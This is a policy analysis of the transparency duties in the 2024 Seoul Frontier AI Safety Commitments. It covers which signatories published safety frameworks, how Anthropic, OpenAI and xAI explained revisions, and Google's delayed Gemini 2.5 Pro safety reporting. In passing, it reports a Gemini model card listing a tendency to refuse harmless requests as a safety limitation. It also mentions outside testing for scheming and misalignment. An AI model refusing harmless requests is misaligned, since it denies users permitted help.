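# Transparency Duties and the Commercial-Sensitivity Exception in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

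## What the companies promised to disclose, and to whom

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises by AI companies about how they will manage severe risks from their most capable models and how open they will be about it. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, six months after the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists the sixteen companies that agreed to the text: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, Zhipu.ai, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined on 7 February 2025, bringing the total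 to twenty.

Press coverage sometimes gets the date of the Seoul summit wrong. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini*, put it in February 2024, though an earlier report in Fortune (2025) had the right month. The Seoul commitments are also separate from the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024, "The World and Japan" Database), another text for companies, which dates from 22 May and deals with the growth of the AI industry and its benefits to society.

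No law enforces the promises. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, welcomed them in the press release but said "other regulatory measures" would have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, described them as groundwork for domestic regulation. There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. At Bletchley, four major developers had agreed to let the British government test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to do so. A spokesperson for the responsible British ministry said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked, for its report *AI Seoul Summit*, whether voluntary commitments were enough.

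### The text and its terms

The text opens with two paragraphs of general undertakings, followed by eight numbered paragraphs in three groups, then definitions. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI governance documents, reproduces it in full. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records one update since publication, which added the later signatories.

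Paragraphs I to VI are about managing risk. Companies will assess the risks of a model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training (I). They will set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated (II). They will explain how they intend to keep risks below those thresholds (III) and what they will do if a model reaches one, which in the extreme means not developing or deploying it (IV). They will keep investing in their ability to do these things (V) and assign people and resources to the work (VI). Only paragraphs VII and VIII are mainly about disclosure, but the unnumbered opening paragraphs also contain several disclosure duties.

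The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the end of the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This standard changes whenever a better model is released, and in practice each company decides whether its own model meets it. OpenAI used similar reasoning in 2025 when, as Nolan reported, it said it would publish no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's own reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. The Seoul definition gives OpenAI's argument some support, whether or not publishing no report was good safety policy.

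Paragraph VII lists home governments among the "trusted actors" that may receive information the public does not. A home government is the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. Going by the list in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, nine of the original sixteen companies are based in the United States, two each in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each in Canada, China and France. The British government helped to secure the promises and runs one of the best-known testing institutes, but it is not the home government of any of the twenty signatories. The text does not define a trusted actor, and a company that shares information with British testers does so because it has chosen to trust them.

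A model card, which some companies call a system card, is the report a company publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, limits and safety tests. The Seoul commitments do not use the term, although the practice was familiar by then. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a survey of company practices published just before the Bletchley summit, treated model cards as a form of transparency report and compared such documentation to the leaflets in medicine boxes.

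A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a company's models or reviews its safety claims, such as the research non-profit METR. Governments have their own testing bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It tests models before and after release, in voluntary collaboration with developers. A minister told Parliament in October 2025 that it had tested over 30 models since November 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary questions and answers.

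### The disclosure duties, one by one

To show how they have met the commitments, the signatories agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the AI summit in France, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, three days after the last four companies signed. A safety framework is a published document that explains how a company assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) divides its contents into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. Under Paragraph II, companies "should" explain how they arrived at their thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would pose an intolerable risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) counts twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025.

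The signatories expected their approaches to evolve with the science, and promised to "provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". A company therefore falls short if it posts a new version without comment or lists its edits without giving reasons. The duty covers a company's approach to all eight numbered paragraphs, including the two on transparency, so a company that decides to disclose less than before must publicly explain that decision too.

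**Reporting capabilities and limitations.** In the second opening paragraph, the companies "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices". One of these is to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and the uses for which the model is and is not appropriate. Others include red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, and investing in cybersecurity. Fortune quotes a nearly identical line on public reporting from an earlier G7 code of conduct.

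Newspaper summaries tend to overstate this duty. In Nolan's account, the companies promised to "publicly report" both capabilities and risk assessments. The list item covers capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. Risk assessments come under paragraph I, so the promise to be open about them is in paragraph VII, which lets a company invoke the exception. The two categories sometimes overlap, since a finding that a model can help with a cyberattack is both a fact about its capabilities and the result of a risk assessment. Still, anyone who accuses a company of hiding its test results should know which promise would require it to disclose them.

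**Transparency about implementation.** Paragraph VII has two sentences, each concerning a different audience. In the first, companies commit to "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above (I-VI)". They are excused where disclosure "would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information", if it would do so "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Because paragraph I covers training, this duty extends to much more than a model card usually contains. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists things a company could disclose before it starts to train a model, including the expected dates, the computing power, the predicted capability level and the outside bodies it has hired to test the result.

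The second sentence covers whatever the company keeps from the public. Companies "should still share more detailed information" with trusted actors, "including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". Belfield gives an example of how the two sentences could work together. A company tells the public whether its data centre is secure enough to meet the commitments. It also tells its home government which of five recognised security levels it operates at and what physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures it has taken.

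Under paragraph VIII, companies will "explain how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks of each company's models, judging whether its framework is adequate, and checking whether the company follows it. External actors include governments, civil society, academics and the public.

| Duty | Who receives the information | Strength of the wording | Deadline | Does the exception apply? |
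|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (opening) | The public | "undertake" | The AI summit in France, 10 February 2025 | No |
| Explain changes of approach (opening) | The public | "will" | None; the duty arises when the approach changes | No |
| Report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses (opening) | The public | "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices" | None | No |
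| Be transparent about implementing paragraphs I–VI (paragraph VII, first sentence) | The public | "will" | None | Yes |
| Share more detail than the public gets (paragraph VII, second sentence) | Trusted actors, including the home government or a body it appoints | "should", "as appropriate" | None | No; the duty concerns what the company cannot share publicly |
| Explain the part outsiders play (paragraph VIII) | No recipient named | "will", "if at all" | None | No |

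### Where the exception applies

The exception appears in one of the six rows. It qualifies the promise of public transparency about paragraphs I to VI, so it does not cover paragraph VIII. A company that leaves out the details of a dangerous-capability test can try to rely on the exception, but it needs another justification if it publishes no framework, revises one without giving reasons, or does not explain what part outsiders play.

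The exception does not excuse a company from publishing a framework, because the opening paragraph sets out that duty separately, with its own deadline and no qualification. A company might still argue that the exception covers the framework's contents, since the framework is one way of providing transparency on paragraphs I to VI. This is plausible for particular details, such as the exact security controls around a model.

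Paragraph VIII has a different weakness. It requires a company to say whether outsiders are involved in scrutinizing it, but the words "if at all" mean that the company can comply by stating that none are.

It is less clear where the explanation belongs and how specific it has to be. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body whose members include several signatories, matches each paragraph of the commitments to a part of a safety framework. A footnote describes paragraph VIII as a commitment to explain the role of outsiders within the framework. Placing the explanation in the framework is the Forum's own addition. It settles who receives the explanation, because a framework is a public document, but it also suggests that one general statement is enough. Nolan instead describes a promise to disclose whether outside bodies had been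 involved in testing the companies' models, which sounds like something a reader should find for each release.

The wording slightly supports the Forum's reading, because it refers to outsiders' part in "the process of assessing the risks" and does not mention individual models or releases. But the Forum's brief narrows the duty more than the wording allows. Its main text has companies indicate how outsiders helped to develop the framework, but leaves out their part in assessing models and in checking whether the company follows its own rules. The brief is also weaker than paragraph VII, which says companies "will" be publicly transparent, whereas the brief recommends that they "consider committing" to share information about their risk assessments.

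Earlier texts also limited disclosure. Under the commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023, public reports were to include safety evaluations "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", as quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). That limit does not explicitly mention commercial secrets. The UK government's 2023 survey said that companies should remove commercially sensitive information before publication and could give it to governments instead. The Seoul commitments kept commercial sensitivity as a ground for withholding information but added a proportionality test, which weighs the harm of a disclosure against its benefit to society. On paper this is stricter on companies than the UK advice, because a secret's commercial value alone no longer justifies withholding it.

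### What the text leaves out

The framework is the only item with a deadline. Companies also promise to report on capabilities and limitations, but a report published months after the public starts using a model satisfies the wording about as well as one published the same day. The Seoul text also doesn't define deployment, which matters when a company first offers a model as a "preview". In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers addressed both gaps in an open letter to Google about the late report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. According to Nolan, they wanted Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible and to publish its safety evaluations on a set timeline.

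A company that wants to withhold information also decides whether withholding it is justified, and no one is assigned to review that decision. The UK government's 2023 survey had suggested that "an independent review panel of multidisciplinary experts" could oversee companies' policies on what to share. The Seoul commitments include no such panel, and the British government has not taken on the role itself. In July 2025 the government was asked in a parliamentary question for its assessment of whether Google had complied with the commitments in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, mentioned continuing discussions between UK AISI and developers, and welcomed Google's recently published framework. In her answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), she did not say whether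 Google had complied.

Perhaps the most serious gap for an outside reader is that companies have no duty to record what they withhold. A company that relies on the exception need not say so, describe the kind of information it left out, or specify which of the two grounds it had in mind. If a model card has no results for some dangerous capability, the reader cannot tell whether the company never ran the test or ran it and judged the results too sensitive to publish. This is odd, since the companies did promise to explain changes of approach publicly.

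Finally, there is no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Asked in the same month what the government was doing to make sure that signatories honoured theirs, Clark repeated that the government expected them to do so and named no consequence for a company that did not. The answer is reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A House of Commons committee has asked the government whether voluntary commitments from frontier AI companies remain sufficient, or whether it is considering additional legal requirements.

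## Checking that a framework was published and that changes were explained

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest disclosure duty to check, because it has a deadline and the exception does not apply to it. A reader has to check whether a public document exists, whether the company released it by 10 February 2025, and whether it focuses on severe risks and covers paragraphs I to VI. The sentence that sets the deadline does not mention those paragraphs, but paragraph VIII, in AGORA's copy of the text, refers to a company's "safety framework (as described under I-VI)". A general statement of AI principles or a document about a single product therefore does not meet the duty.

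The definitions at the end of the text add a criterion for thresholds: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." If nobody could tell from a framework which test result would count as a breach, the company has not met its commitment in paragraph II.

### The count in December 2025

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, lists twelve of the twenty signatories as having a framework in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic. Six had none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two had published different kinds of document. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices without setting out how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung had released a safety framework for on-device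 AI, meaning models that run on the user's phone or computer.

Ten of the twelve frameworks came from the original sixteen signatories. The other two came from Nvidia and Magic, which signed three days before the deadline. MiniMax and 01.AI signed the same day but had not published a framework ten months later.

The Seoul commitments did not prompt all twelve frameworks. Anthropic released the first version of its framework in September 2023, eight months before the summit. When METR first surveyed the field in August 2024, it found three such documents, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the other nine came later.

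Twelve is also a generous count. In its December 2025 report, METR checks each framework for nine elements, which the table below matches to the closest paragraphs of the Seoul commitments. "Model weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run.

| Paragraph | Element | Frameworks that contain it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (assess risks) | Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
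| I (assess risks) | Tests that bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| II (set thresholds) | Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| III (reduce risks) | Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| III (reduce risks) | Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| IV (act when a threshold is reached) | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
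| IV (act when a threshold is reached) | Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| V (keep improving) | Plans for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| VI (assign responsibility) | Accountability measures | 12 | None |

Six frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Amazon's lacks only the conditions for halting development. Cohere's lacks five. It deals mainly with risks to the company's business customers, such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs, but also covers malware and child sexual exploitation. A strict reader could reasonably group it with IBM's document and count eleven frameworks.

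A gap in the table is a reason to read the document itself, not proof of a breach. The Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by capabilities, safeguards, deployment setting or estimates of risk. Nvidia, for example, sorts its models into risk categories by capability, intended use and degree of autonomy, which might satisfy paragraph II without a capability threshold. Paragraph IV is harder to read another way, yet four of the twelve frameworks had no conditions for halting development.

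### Disputed and outdated entries

Sources disagree on whether Zhipu belongs among the six. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a scoring sheet from a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, lists Zhipu, under its newer name Z.ai, as having published a framework and as implementing it. The sheet dates from November 2025. A month later, METR counted twelve frameworks and still did not include one from Zhipu.

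METR's index is the better evidence because it points to the documents themselves. The institute's sheet records a status, which for some companies rests on their own survey answers. The sheet lists xAI as having "substantially implemented" its framework, based on xAI's own answer, and gives Google DeepMind and Meta a lower status. Until someone can point to a framework from Zhipu, the company belongs with those that have not published one.

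xAI had only a draft to show in February 2025. It gave itself until 10 May to finish the document and missed that date too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. An earlier copy of METR's list still has the word "draft" beside xAI's framework, and the later copy does not. The Seoul text does not rule out drafts. But the companies undertook to "demonstrate how they have achieved" responsible development, and a draft mostly shows what a company is considering. The fairest description is that xAI published something on time and a finished framework late.

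All these figures are now a year old. Companies that already had frameworks have continued to revise them, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's alone. The six companies that had no published framework in the December 2025 count may have published one since, so anyone who wants to criticise one of them by name at the end of 2026 should check its website first.

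New rules have complicated that search. Developers can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code asks them to give regulators an unredacted framework, but they have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A company could therefore give regulators a complete framework and still break its Seoul promise to publish one.

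Some companies also keep more than one document. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, and FoxxeLabs' *Frontier AI Labs Launch Coordinated Misalignment Risk Assessment Initiative* mentions a "Frontier Governance Framework" that OpenAI published on 28 May 2026. A promise that disappears from one document may have moved to another, so a reader should check them all before concluding that the company has dropped it.

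### How a watchdog judged the signatories at the deadline

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors technology companies, graded the original sixteen signatories just after the deadline in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. According to its press release, carried in the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short on Safety Promises* (2025), ten of the sixteen fell short on at least one component of the commitments. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-minus. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, divides the same results into six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly met them and six that fell short.

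The ITU's wording overstates what the tracker covered. The tracker dealt with the promise to adopt policies for evaluating and limiting severe risks, which is one part of the Seoul commitments, so a company could pass and still report nothing about its next model.

The numbers fit METR's list. Six of the original signatories (Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, IBM and Samsung) had no framework for severe risks. These are probably the six that failed outright. The four that partly complied would then be companies with a framework that the Midas Project found incomplete. In its press release, the Midas Project named Meta and xAI among the ten companies that failed or only partly complied.

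METR later found all nine elements in Meta's framework, which was still the first version. METR recorded whether a framework addressed a subject, while the Midas Project judged whether the company had done what it promised on that subject. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Anyone who cites either result should mention which kind of judgment it is. The Midas Project's grades are one advocacy group's opinion, but its basic finding, that a large minority of the signatories had no suitable document at the deadline, does not depend on them.

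### Whether the companies without a framework gave a reason

METR's list gives no reason for any of the six missing frameworks, and the commercial-sensitivity exception could not justify their absence. Mistral has come closest to a public defence. After it finished last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the company complained that the institute's approach penalised open-source work. Anyone can download the weights of Mistral's models, so its customers decide how to deploy them and can add the safety controls they need. Mistral also objected to a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

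Mistral's reply to its bad grade does not explain why it had not published a framework, and it does not appeal to commercial sensitivity. Mistral argued for more openness, which is hard to reconcile with its failure to publish. A company that releases model weights can still publish a framework, as Meta, long known for its downloadable models, did.

Being well behind the frontier is a weak defence for not publishing a framework, particularly for a company that chose to sign a text about frontier AI. It might be better than other defences, since the Seoul commitments do not cover such a company's models and the company could argue that it has nothing to write a framework about. But two signatories in roughly that position still wrote frameworks. Magic, which develops AI for programming, committed to a full system of dangerous-capability tests once its models score above 50% on LiveCodeBench,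 a public coding benchmark. G42 starts with simple benchmarks and presumes that a model is safe on a given capability if it scores lower than another organisation's model that evaluators have already found to be below the threshold. Otherwise, G42 tests further. METR has also drafted an example framework for companies that have yet to reach the frontier.

### What a proper explanation of a change looks like

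To judge whether a company has explained a revision, a reader needs both the old and new versions. The company's list of changes is useful, but the company chose what to include, so it is worth comparing the passages on thresholds, safeguards and halting directly. Each substantive change should have a specific reason, not a general one such as "the science is evolving", which could be given for any change, including a bad one.

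Later rules are more specific than the Seoul text. Companies that sign the EU code agree to attach a change log to every update, with a version number, a date and a description of "how and why" they made it. California's Senate Bill 53 gives large developers 30 days to publish a materially modified framework and a justification for the change. The Seoul commitments prescribe no format, so a blog post is enough if it contains the reasons.

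The companies promise less than this in their frameworks, so a company can follow its own update clause and still break the Seoul commitment. In the update clauses that METR quotes from all twelve frameworks, only Anthropic commits to a change log, and no company commits to giving reasons. Microsoft promises to make updates public "where appropriate", a qualification that the Seoul text does not contain. OpenAI describes who reviews proposed changes and how often.

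### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, opens by describing the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer contains that promise in the same form. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the more demanding safeguards are in the industry recommendations, and Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also makes some commitments that apply only if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

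Anthropic announced the change on the day it took effect and gave its reasons at length. In the introduction to the new policy, it acknowledges that the previous version committed the company to reducing risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic now thinks this could backfire, because if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

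In an accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons:

- Its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. Slower laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
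- Governments have been slow to act on AI safety, and the political climate has shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

The higher levels of safeguards were still undefined, and the post also describes Anthropic's decision not to define them so loosely that it could easily comply.

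This is a good explanation by the Seoul standard because the reasons are public and specific, and they address the most important change. The presentation is weaker. In the post, the company describes restructuring the policy and making "more realistic unilateral commitments", but it doesn't say plainly that it has withdrawn its old promise. Readers have to open the policy itself to learn that. Anthropic's public version log includes a redline, a marked-up comparison with the previous text, for version 2.2 and for each of the four updates after 3.0, but not for 3.0 itself. This is more an inconvenience than a failure, since a redline of a complete rewrite might have been unreadable and all the earlier versions are still available.

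Critics object to the decision itself. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger levels. They called this "moving the goalposts", Axios reported. Axios also noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on AI risk and that its panel shares many of its concerns. Anthropic had already responded in the policy, arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe. The company did explain its decision, even if some readers find the argument unconvincing.

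Explaining a new method satisfies the duty to give reasons, but it does not obviously release a company from the commitment the method was meant to fulfil. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approaches "to meeting" the outcomes it sets, and it lists under those outcomes the paragraph IV commitment not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below the thresholds. Anthropic does not mention the Seoul commitments in its post, so it does not explain how it reconciles its change with paragraph IV.

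### Anthropic's smaller updates

Small revisions are a better test of whether a developer habitually explains its changes, because few people pay attention to them. Anthropic's log has an entry for each one, but the explanations vary in quality.

The entry for version 2.0, from October 2024, is among the best because it covers both a missed deadline and the reason for changing the rule. Anthropic reported that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval set by its old policy ended. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.

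Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, narrowed the company's stricter security standard by changing a footnote. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it was meant to stop. The new footnote excludes both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, a wider group. Anthropic listed this in the log as a minor revision without giving a reason there, and referred readers to the policy's own change log for details. Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards for the first time that same month. A company that narrows a standard just as it begins to apply it should put the reason where people will see it.

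The updates of May and July 2026 revised two thresholds. In both cases, the reason given in the log is that Anthropic wanted "to better track the threat model of concern". In version 3.0, the higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" moderately resourced expert teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes models that can replace the scarce world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, and the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. The threshold now requires more help from the model but less harm, so it is hard to tell, even with the log, whether a given model would reach it sooner or later than before.

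The threshold for automated AI research changed in a similar way. In version 3.0, a model reached it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.4, a model also reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if progress has at least doubled for reasons that plausibly include automation. The doubling is measured against both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. Anthropic explained in its April 2026 log entry why the original wording was ambiguous, but did not explain in the July entry why it chose these tests.

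The July update also ended a requirement to share full internal versions of Anthropic's risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance. Anthropic must now share them with at least 200 employees. The log records this change clearly but without a reason. Anthropic almost always discloses changes to the public but is less consistent about explaining them.

### OpenAI in 2025 and xAI in 2026

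In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the "beta" of its Preparedness Framework with Version 2. The two versions differ in their risk thresholds. Under the beta, OpenAI found in September 2024 that its o1-preview and o1-mini models had reached its "medium risk threshold" because they could help experts with the operational planning of known biological threats. The thresholds that METR quotes from Version 2 are High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

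A finding like the one about o1-preview would therefore no longer cross a named threshold, which affects what the public can learn from a rating. Under the Seoul promise, OpenAI must give a reason for this specific change. Calling its framework "a living document" does not give one, so a reader assessing the revision should look for the reason in what OpenAI published alongside it.

xAI's recent revisions are harder to defend. The framework that METR described in December 2025 covered malicious use and loss of control, and offered "quantitative thresholds" for them. At the end of that month xAI (2025) issued a new version and declared that it complied with California's law. Six months later came another. xAI (2026) now names four areas of risk, adding harmful manipulation and treating cyberattacks separately from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also undertakes to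 continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, whereas METR had found no conditions for halting development in the earlier framework. On the other hand, the chapters on assessing and reducing risk refer to benchmarks without giving any numerical limits.

Some of these changes look like improvements, but the duty to give reasons applies to improvements too. The introduction to the June 2026 framework does not compare it with its predecessor. xAI writes there that it may change its approach "as we gain further experience and insights", which does not explain the changes it had just made. Much of the new vocabulary comes from the EU code, so regulation is the likely motive, but xAI does not state this in the framework. A justification on a separate page would satisfy the Seoul commitment, and California's law requires xAI to publish one within 30 days if the modification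 was material.

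## Checking what is reported at a model's release, and who tested it

When a company releases a model, readers can check whether the company followed its safety framework, usually by reading the model card. Some companies split this information across several documents. For example, the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, has a companion report on severe risks, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Because a short model card may have companion documents, it is worth looking for them before criticising the company for reporting too little.

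### What a reader should find

The Seoul commitments contain no template for a release report. Most of its contents follow from the transparency duty in paragraph VII.

| What to look for | Duty it answers to | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses | Current best practices (opening) | No |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities, with dates | Paragraph VII, on carrying out I | Yes |
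| Results compared with the thresholds | Paragraph VII, on carrying out II | Yes |
| Safeguards, and evidence that they work | Paragraph VII, on carrying out I and III | Yes |
| Reasons for releasing the model, and who decided | Paragraph VII, on carrying out IV and VI | Yes |
| Outsiders who assessed the model, and what they did | Paragraph VIII | No |

Companies promise to assess a model before they deploy it. A reader can confirm that they did so only if the report gives the date when testing finished, or at least identifies the version the company tested. It also helps to know how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full abilities, because a test done with little effort can make a dangerous model look safe.

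A test score means little until someone compares it with a threshold. In paragraph II, as AGORA reproduces it, companies also undertake to monitor "how close a model or system is" to a breach, so it isn't enough to report only that a model is below the threshold. Google's eventual reporting on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model goes further, and readers can follow the reasoning from the tests to the conclusion even if they disagree with it. According to the AI Agent Index, an MIT database, Google gave the model three sets of test questions on biology and weapons-related knowledge and added a qualitative assessment. It found that the model could produce detailed technical knowledge of biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, but that no current Gemini model consistently or completely got a user through the key bottlenecks. Google concluded that the model had not reached its threshold of significant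 help to an attacker with few resources.

Readers should be able to tell from the rating which safeguards to expect. In the 2026 system card *GPT-5.5 Instant*, OpenAI treats an Instant model as High capability for the first time, in both cybersecurity and the combined area of biology and chemistry. The card has a separate section on the safeguards for each area.

The report should also explain how the company judged that the remaining risk stays below its thresholds, as paragraph IV requires. Naming the committee that approved the release is relevant to paragraph VI, on assigning responsibility, but doesn't replace that explanation.

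An explanation under paragraph VIII is most useful when it names the outside evaluators, describes what they tested and gives the dates. The commitments do not spell out these details, but some developers were already naming evaluators in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table of tests that companies had reported, lists an outside evaluation of autonomy and AI research skills by METR and, in a separate entry, external testing for scheming and misalignment by Apollo Research. A later edition lists an outside assessment of hacking skills by Pattern Labs.

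### Gemini 2.5 Pro, from release to open letter

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone for free on 25 March 2025. The company advertised that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it clearly met the Seoul definition of frontier AI. Google published no safety report with the model. Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, pointed out within days that the word "safety" did not appear in Google's announcement.

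On 2 April (day 8), a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release through "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer Fortune's question about whether the British or American government institute had evaluated the model. By 9 April (day 15), the company had still not published the report, and Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described the omission as an apparent violation of the company's promises.

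On 16 April, 22 days after release, Google relabelled the model from "Experimental" to "Preview" and published its first model card for it. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives many benchmark scores, such as 84.0% on a set of difficult science questions and 63.8% on a test of software engineering. It is much less specific about safety. It lists evaluations under Google's Frontier Safety Framework among the tests, but gives no results for them.

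The safety figures in the card come from automated tests of more ordinary matters, such as compliance with content policies. Google reports them only as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, violations in the text test fell by 3.6 percentage points, but a reader cannot tell how often either model broke the rules. Google says the main safety limitations are a sometimes preachy tone and a tendency to refuse harmless requests.

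The card also falls short on the release decision and external evaluation. Google writes that its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the evidence and "made release decisions", but doesn't give the council's reasons. The card mentions evaluators "who sit outside of the model development team", but they may still work for Google, which a hasty reader could miss. It mentions no evaluator from outside the company.

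*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the model's documentation "meager". Bankston suggested that results might be missing because Google had not finished its safety tests, or because it had adopted a policy of withholding results until the model reached all its users.

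The results came on 28 April, day 34. According to the magazine TIME, Google added a 17-page document on specific evaluations, in which it concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google also mentioned external testers for the first time, without naming them. It published further technical reports up to June. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper from an activist group, notes that none of these reports named the testers or stated whether governments had taken part.

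The parliamentarians' open letter followed on 29 August, day 157. It had 60 signatories according to press reports, and the page carrying PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. They include MPs, peers, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. One signatory is the former defence secretary Des Browne. PauseAI volunteers had emailed their MPs to ask for support.

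In the letter, the signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust", relying mainly on paragraph VIII. They asked Google to define deployment, give a timetable for reports, and identify the government agencies and independent evaluators involved in each release, with the exact dates of their tests. They were a little unfair about the timing. They wrote that a minimal model card appeared a month after the release, but the first one appeared after 22 days, and they did not mention the test results that Google added on 28 April.

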